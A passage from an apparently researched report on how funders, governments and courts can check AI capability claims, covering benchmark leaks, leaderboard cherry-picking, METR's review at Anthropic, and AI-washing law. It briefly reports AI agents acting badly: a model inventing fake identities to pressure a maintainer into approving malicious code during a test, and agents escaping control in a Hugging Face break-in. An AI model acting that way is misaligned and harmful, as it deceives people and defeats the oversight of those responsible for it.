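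In research policy, American officials have come closest to using AI's mathematical results as an argument about money in the White House report on "legacy" research institutions, which used them as a case study. In line with the report, a White House directive in July 2026 gave individual scientists priority over universities for $200 billion a year of federal research money, though Deng writes that nobody yet knows how that would work. But when the Wall Street Journal asked about the administration's changes to grants, a spokeswoman said that the government would stop paying for "politicized research" and fund the "best science". Her answer was about politics, so the case study may have been one more argument for a policy that the White House already wanted.

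### What students and universities are doing

Universities and students have to decide whether to prepare for expert careers before they know whether governments will pay for them. At 55 major American research universities, 15% fewer students entered doctoral programmes in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, the second large drop in a row. An essay in the Boston Review estimated that mathematics lost about 200 doctoral places in one year. It calculated that the market value of the companies working on AI and mathematics could pay for 200 doctorates a year for 500 years.

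That comparison shows where investors are putting their money, but not why the doctoral places disappeared. Universities pay doctoral students partly from research grants, and the grants had become unreliable. Two thirds of the research scientists surveyed by the Boston Globe were advising promising students to avoid academic careers, which the Brennan Center attributes to uncertainty about funding. Universities would also admit fewer students if they expected AI to replace researchers, so the figures alone cannot show which cause was responsible. But the 15% covers every field, including many in which AI has made little difference, which suggests that funding was the cause.

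Mathematicians' opinions of AI vary too widely to explain a single trend. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes views ranging from total opposition, which the mathematician M. Weinreich argued for in August 2026, to enthusiasm for mathematics produced without people. Some mathematicians have changed their behaviour. Tsimerman, for example, stopped taking graduate students.

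Medical students faced a similar choice earlier, after Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. In 2020 Cherry Sit and colleagues published a survey of 484 students at 19 British medical schools, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology. The students were describing their intentions, and some may have had no interest in radiology anyway. But hospitals still needed radiologists, so any students put off by the forecast gave up a good career.

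## How do funders and governments check a claim now?

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's model can do some kind of research. If it can, she thinks there is a 95% chance the company would announce it. She thinks there is a 50% chance the company would make the same announcement even if the model couldn't, because the company is raising money and outsiders can't try the model.

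In 1,000 hypothetical cases like this, the ability is real in 200, and the company announces it in 190 of those. The company also announces it in 400 of the 800 cases where it isn't real. The funder hears 590 announcements, of which 190 are true, so an announcement should raise her belief that the ability is real from 20% to only 32%.

Now suppose somebody independent tests all 590 models. A model with the ability passes with probability 0.9, and a model without it passes with probability 0.05. We would then expect 171 of the 190 models with the ability to pass, along with 20 of the other 400. If the model passes, she should be about 90% sure it has the ability, because 171 of the 191 passes come from models that do. If it fails, she should be about 5% sure.

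Statisticians get the same answer by multiplying odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The announcement is 1.9 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.95 ÷ 0.5), and a pass is 18 times as likely (0.9 ÷ 0.05). Multiplying 1/4 by 1.9 and by 18 gives odds of about 8.6 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

Passing a test is much stronger evidence than an announcement because a model without the ability rarely passes. In practice, the strength of that evidence depends on who has seen the questions, how many tries the company gets, and who decides what to publish.

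### FrontierMath and First Proof

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. *FrontierMath* (Glazer, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reported that the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI said that its new o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed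 verbally not to train its models on the material, and that his group should have been more open with contributors.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But the funder in the example can no longer assume that a model without the ability passes only 5% of the time. If access to the solutions raised that figure to 50%, 200 of the 400 false claimants would pass along with the 171 genuine ones, and she could be only 46% sure that a model that passed had the ability.

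Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied*. OpenAI's 25% result from December came from a different version that used far more computing power, and Epoch AI had also changed the set of problems. The 25% may therefore have been accurate, but customers couldn't buy the model that scored it.

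First Proof, the test built from mathematicians' unpublished research, prevents leaks by keeping the answers from companies during the test. *First Proof* (2026), by Mohammed Abouzaid, Andrew Blumberg, Martin Hairer and colleagues, describes the first round, in which eleven mathematicians posted ten questions on 5 February 2026. They had already answered all ten, but they encrypted the answers and released them about a week later. Hairer, who had called mathematics "safe", was one of the eleven.

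The questions were secure, but the companies had a lot of control over how answers were chosen and judged. OpenAI first said that six of its answers were probably correct, then cut this to five after experts found a fault in one. For some problems, it had used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts. Google DeepMind reported that its Aletheia agent had solved six, based on the majority view of experts it had consulted. Independent referees marked the later round, in which AI answered seven of the ten questions.

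First Proof is hard to repeat because each question can be used only once. For each new round, mathematicians have to hold back results they could have published and then find people to mark the answers. Epoch AI, by contrast, can run FrontierMath on each new model when it comes out.

The open Erdős problems in Epoch AI's newer benchmark avoid both issues, because they have no known solutions to leak and the Lean proof checker verifies the answers. But the best model solved only two of the 68 in September. On a test this hard, even a very capable model will usually fail a given problem, so a funder learns little from a failure.

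### Twenty-seven tries on a leaderboard

Many buyers compare models on Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site ranks the models by these votes. The site began as a project at Berkeley, and the company that now runs it, LMArena, has raised venture capital and sells evaluations to AI developers.

Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could enter many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

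Suppose each company can retake the funder's test 27 times and report only a pass. A model without the ability has a 5% chance of passing each time, so if the tries are independent, it fails all 27 with probability 0.95^27, or about 25%. About 300 of the 400 companies making false claims can then show the funder a pass, as can nearly all of the 190 making true ones. A pass raises the probability that a claim is true only from 32% to 39%, which hardly justifies paying for the test.

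LMArena replied that any developer could test privately, and that a lucky score doesn't last because visitors keep voting after a model's release. Trying 27 versions and selling the best is also ordinary product development. That defence works if the company releases the version that earned the score. Meta had advertised second place for an "experimental" Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but the downloadable version later came 32nd, and LMArena tightened its rules.

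Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely available weights together received about 30%. Developers can use that data to learn what voters like. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome too.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science department, which funds it. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both were set up as AI safety institutes and renamed in 2025. They depend largely on agreements with AI companies to see a model before its release.

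In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model was better at finding software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and restricted access to it. AISI published its own results within days, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set of puzzles, the model had to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier.

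AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a human professional would need about 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These results supported the main part of Anthropic's claim. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI said it could not tell whether the model could take over a well-defended system. Three successes in ten attempts is also consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%.

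Testing powerful models carries its own risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic says a later model, Claude Mythos 5, invented fake identities during an AISI test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model with benchmark scores close to those of American models about two months old. In its best-known check of the year, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leaders, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. Some of CAISI's tests used questions that were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them. CAISI also found V4 cheap for what it could do and called it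 the most capable Chinese model so far.

Readers have some reason to be careful here, because the Commerce Department also enforces the American restrictions on selling chips to China and would like to see a large gap between American and Chinese models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model and repeat the public tests, but outsiders can't check the results of the private ones, which are kept secret so that developers can't train on the questions.

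The two institutes have published mostly on hacking, biology, and how far one country is ahead of others. Neither set out to measure whether AI could replace a chemist or a mathematician.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic also claims that Claude speeds up the research that produces the next Claude. Outsiders can't test this on a public model because the evidence is inside the company. So METR, the independent evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, sent people to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

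According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It did not request or get direct access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safer.

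METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all this. It is funded by donations but depends on companies for access, and it added that it might lose that access if it criticised a company's redactions.

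Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. The published evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

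| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

A pace of 1.9 means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its earlier rate. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Most of the other analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive than it was.

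The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Someone who looked only at released models could argue that 2026 brought a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks that was a defensible reading until METR added the internal models. Outsiders who relied on public products would have underestimated the pace of progress.

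METR estimated that AI accounts for around 80% of the current speed-up, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated that their own work had sped up about 12 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how both this figure and a doubling of the overall pace could be right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Better models come from better methods and more computing. Computing has not been growing any faster than before, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

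Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Without more computing, doubling progress would then take four times as much work, and tripling it would take nine times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that doubling progress now takes closer to ten times as much work.

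In Cotra's simplest projection, faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, and this leads to superintelligence within a year. METR published no forecast for future models, and it described AI as still unable to make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. An official who heard about the projection and the assessment in the same week could easily mistake the projection for a METR finding.

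Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and the analysis of what might slow things down. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as protection against competitors but acknowledged that they made the work harder to check.

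So readers have to take METR's word for much of this. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them towards finding one. METR has also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) rejected the argument in the company's February risk report, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much.

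Redaction on this scale can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an earlier exercise on AI agents that might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies withheld anything important to its conclusions. The exercise did not cover how fast a company was inventing new methods, which is what a competitor would most like to know.

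In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News services repeated this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the private version, and Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

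The number two matters because Anthropic crosses the threshold in its safety policy if its pace reaches twice the fastest it sustained before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause. METR said readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

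This is a clear case of understatement. The public sentence was accurate for a figure of 1.97, but it led people to think the company was well below its own threshold. Nobody outside the company could have known otherwise without seeing the private figures. In the same week as METR's report, Anthropic's S-1 said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra, and the amended S-1 of 10 November said that it had met it.

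Most of METR's checks are much less thorough than this one. For its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including the scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit the text, which METR then approved. If a company reports that METR has evaluated a model, a funder should find out what kind of evaluation it was.

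On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it would expand outside access by giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. According to a Japanese account, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

Even with full access, an evaluator needs tests that still distinguish between models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warned on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities are getting harder to measure. Once a model answers nearly every question in a benchmark, a better model can't score much higher, so the index doesn't show its progress.

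### The cryptography findings

In cryptography the government can see evidence that the public can't. On 2 December 2026 three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be accurate if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit today, but officials who each read only one of the notices would have come away with quite different impressions.

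The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had some weeks earlier asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and when Faisal (2026) wrote *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report. Jim VandeHei of Axios compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). On 8 December the agency disputed the reports and said that it wasn't slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

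The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for encryption that quantum computers can't break. The statement does not announce a pause or name any affected algorithm. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

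Nobody outside the company can check this claim. Anthropic was able to publish its attack on HAWK in July because no one was using that scheme, but publishing an attack on a system in daily use would help criminals. A company could still prove its ability without revealing its method. If it says it can break a signature scheme, for example, outsiders can choose a message and ask for a forged signature on it, which anyone can quickly verify. But even that would show attackers which scheme has a weakness.

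An outsider can judge the companies' actions instead. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before, which takes money and staff time they would be unlikely to spend for publicity. But every organisation has to make this move eventually because of quantum computers, so the only extra cost is that of doing it sooner.

The NSA employs some of the world's best code-breakers, so its alarm is better evidence than a company's. But it also collects other countries' secrets, which gives it a reason to want such discoveries kept quiet. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*).

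Bitcoin depends on signatures that some kinds of attack could forge, and the companies had not said whether its mathematics was affected. Investors still reacted to the joint statement, and Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 that day before falling back by mid-afternoon.

### What the bills in Congress would add

Nearly all of these checks depend on the company's consent. Anthropic could have refused to let METR in, and it chose what to redact. Companies also give AISI and CAISI early access voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act, however, lets the EU's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine developers who refuse it access. METR says it gives that office technical help.

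As of 4 December 2026, American lawmakers had put forward three major AI proposals, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ most in what officials could see and when. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Companies could not then choose whether a government tester saw the model first, although a model kept for internal use might never need approval. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

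The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would come closest to making METR's visit to Anthropic a permanent arrangement that the company couldn't end. Officials could presumably read unpublished figures like those METR saw, such as the private estimate behind "not yet by a factor of 2". Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic released several generations of Claude in less time than that.

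Congress can subpoena the evidence for a claim without passing a new law. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report.

Under all three bills, evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a power grid or help someone make a weapon. They might well find a model safe to release without testing whether it can do a biologist's job. A science ministry that wants to know whether AI can do the work of number theorists would have to commission that test itself.

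## When does the law punish an exaggerated AI claim?

American and European laws mainly protect people who hand over money because of an exaggerated claim, so an AI company answers to those who buy its shares or products. No law forbids exaggeration in itself, and officials and research funders who only read the announcement have much less protection.

The main American rule for investors is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which covers any sale of shares, including a private funding round. It forbids misstating a material fact, or leaving one out if that makes the rest misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The speaker must have known that the statement was misleading or recklessly ignored the possibility, so an honest mistake doesn't break the rule. A companion law lets the SEC punish carelessness too, but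 investors can't sue under it.

A company can break the rule without making a false statement. In 2018 the truck maker Nikola published a video of a prototype "in motion", but the truck was moving only because it was rolling down a slope. Nikola paid $125 million in 2021 to settle charges over this and other claims by its founder, according to *The First Real Test*, a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

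In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the US Supreme Court decided that a company's silence about something important breaks Rule 10b-5 only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. By this reasoning, an AI company that never discusses its model's success rate is probably safer than one that tells investors its model can solve open problems while knowing that it fails 99% of the time.

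### Praise, opinions and forecasts

Courts dismiss complaints about puffery, which is praise too vague for an investor to rely on, such as "world-class" or "revolutionary". A statement of present fact, such as "our model solved ten of the twenty problems we tried", is the riskiest kind of claim because an investor can prove it false.

Writing "we believe" before a claim protects a company only partly. In Omnicare (2015), a case about a drug supplier's share offering, the Supreme Court decided that the speaker must actually hold the belief and must not leave out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A company that says it believes its model matches professional chemists, but has never tested it on chemistry, could therefore be liable.

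Under a 1995 law, investors can't successfully sue a listed company over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without those warnings, investors have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The protection doesn't apply to cases brought by the SEC. It also doesn't cover claims about present or past facts, so it may cover "AI will soon write all our code" but not "AI wrote 90% of our code in September".

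A listed company is therefore legally safest when it makes predictions or uses superlatives, such as calling its model revolutionary. Publishing an exact success rate carries more legal risk.

### From a private round to a stock market listing

In a private funding round, the company doesn't have to publish anything. Investors ask their own questions and can write promises into the contract, and disputes may never become public. OpenAI still raises money this way.

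A company preparing an IPO generally can't offer its shares to the public before it files the registration statement, the S-1, and afterwards it can make written offers only in approved forms. Regulators interpret "offer" broadly enough to include an interview that might excite buyers. Google's founders gave such an interview to Playboy before the company's 2004 IPO, and Google had to print all of it in its prospectus, which made the company legally responsible for what they had said. If a company breaks these rules, buyers have a year to demand their money back.

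The limits restrict talk about the shares much more than talk about the technology. A company may keep publishing the kind of factual information it has regularly given its customers. It may also say most things more than 30 days before filing, as long as it doesn't mention the offering. Anthropic's June essay on AI that builds itself appeared almost five months before its public S-1, so it probably fell outside the limits.

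Liability for the S-1 is much stricter than liability under Rule 10b-5. If the registration statement is false or misleading on a material fact, or omits one that the regulations require, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Buyers can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, unless those defendants can show that they checked the statement carefully. Macquarie's protection for silence doesn't apply here to facts the company had to disclose.

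The law caps what buyers can recover. Suppose someone bought Anthropic shares for $111.50 in the first trade and sues over a false statement in the S-1 when the price is $60. The buyer has lost $51.50 a share but can claim at most $23, the difference between the $83 offer price and $60. The company can reduce this further by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

The 1995 statute's protection for forecasts doesn't cover those made in an IPO. A company can still argue in court that the warnings printed beside a forecast kept it from misleading anyone, but the company can't rely on the statute. Now that Anthropic is listed, forecasts it makes after its IPO can qualify for the protection.

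### The AI washing cases

American authorities have used both civil and criminal law against AI washing, as Global Investigations Review (2025) describes. The table gives the best-known cases.

| Case | The claim | What the authorities said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI predicted which companies were "about to make it big" | It didn't have this ability | $225,000 penalty |
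| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, 2024 | Its AI stopped about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analysed no actual data | Chief executive pleaded guilty to fraud; a year and a day in prison |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | Order to stop; no fine, partly because of its poor finances |
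| Nate, 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases without people | Contractors placed the orders by hand | Founder charged; he pleaded not guilty |

The investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions settled with the SEC over their AI claims without admitting or denying the charges (Reuters, *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims*, 2024). Delphia made misleading statements from August 2019 to August 2023, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*, so its fine came to about $56,000 a year. Later in 2024, the SEC settled with another adviser that had claimed to trade automatically using AI (Seward & Kissel, 2024).

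Kubient is the most relevant case for companies going public, because the company put the false comparison in its IPO documents. Its chief executive was also sentenced for inventing revenue, so the case doesn't show that a false AI claim alone would have sent him to prison.

Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, raised more than $40 million for a shopping app. He told investors that it succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, but prosecutors say the rate of automation was "effectively zero". They allege that workers in a Philippine call centre placed the orders, and that the company put investors' orders first so that the app would seem to work smoothly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. The criminal case had a status conference scheduled for 5 November 2026. Until a court rules on a case like this, it will be unclear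 how far liability for AI washing extends.

In April 2026 prosecutors in New York indicted officers of a company that sold AI-driven business automation, but the charges concern what they said about its finances. The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors (EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026)). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that his lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, and for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media. Executives may face charges themselves. Two thirds of the 235 standalone enforcement actions the SEC filed in the year to September charged at least one individual (SEC, 2026).

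Investors also filed seven class actions related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research figures that Quinn Emanuel cites.

None of the companies in the table makes the most advanced models. They got into trouble because their AI barely existed or because people were secretly doing its work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI does remarkable things, and disputes over their claims are about how often it succeeds and how much people helped.

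### Products that don't do what the advertisement says

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers, including small businesses, from deceptive selling. It judges the overall impression an advertisement leaves, so a literally true advertisement can still be deceptive. It also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. A company can therefore break the law by advertising an ability it never tested, even if the product turns out to have it.

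DoNotPay sold what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. Workado advertised a tool that could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. In 2025 the FTC said independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general writing, barely better than chance. Workado had built the tool mostly with academic text, so it had presented a result for academic text as though it applied to all writing. The FTC ordered it to stop making the claim without evidence.

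Sneider (2026), in *AI-Washing Liability*, counts at least 12 FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing since 2024. Companies often pay little because the agency usually can't fine them for a first deception, and because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its easiest way of recovering customers' money.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California, unusually, has a law about what the largest AI companies say. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the text of the act, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help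 with certain weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes control. Larger developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

The prohibition covers both exaggerating a danger and playing it down, but not statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to pay one, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which supported the bill, took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The bill originally allowed $10 million and had no good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

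The rule covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not restrict what a company says about an equally dangerous model trained with fewer.

The "not yet by a factor of 2" sentence in Anthropic's August risk report shows how hard the rule would be to enforce. If Anthropic's safety policy is the framework the law refers to, California could argue that the sentence misled people about how close the company was to one of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic could answer that the sentence was accurate and that the company had shown METR the private figures, and a court might well consider that good faith.

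A company can avoid the rule by saying less, and someone discussing *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that a company's safest course is not to talk about catastrophic risk. The law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published assessments it had promised, including one on losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

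The act also didn't cover the agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the act, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed.

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarised this as an accusation of "deceptive safety claims".

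The older laws may also be more expensive to break. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count each misleading message or each person misled as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

### The nearest European rules

The European Union's rules on unfair commercial practices come closest to covering hype that is literally true. They prohibit a presentation that deceives the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct", if it is likely to affect what the consumer buys. They allow ordinary advertising exaggeration that nobody takes literally. An announcement that makes a chatbot look more reliable than it is could break these rules if Google or OpenAI used it to sell subscriptions in Europe, but a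 paper for mathematicians probably wouldn't.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for answering a Commission request with incorrect or misleading information, even if the public never saw it. The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Using the warnings against the companies

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

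Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's phrase "civilization destruction". It also cites Anthropic's amended S-1, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

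Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender regard such warnings as a form of advertising. The nonprofits' case depends on the warnings being true, and they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The companies could tell the judge that their leaders exaggerated, but then customers and investors who believed the warnings may ask whether the companies misled them. Standing by the warnings would support the nonprofits' account of the danger.

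A warning about future AI doesn't prove that a company's present models break any law, and Altman made his remark months before he co-founded OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including building superintelligence and releasing systems that hack other people's computers. The hacking claim is stronger because breaking into computers was already a crime, while no law in force in California bans building superintelligence.

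The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work, an argument California's Supreme Court accepted from a medical association in 2023. Lawyers were sceptical of such cases before this one, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published in September. No court had ruled on the suit by 13 November.

Companies can also be sued for promising caution. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow down. An executive who wanted to avoid both kinds of lawsuit would say as little as possible about danger, whatever he believed.

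### A true result with a misleading headline

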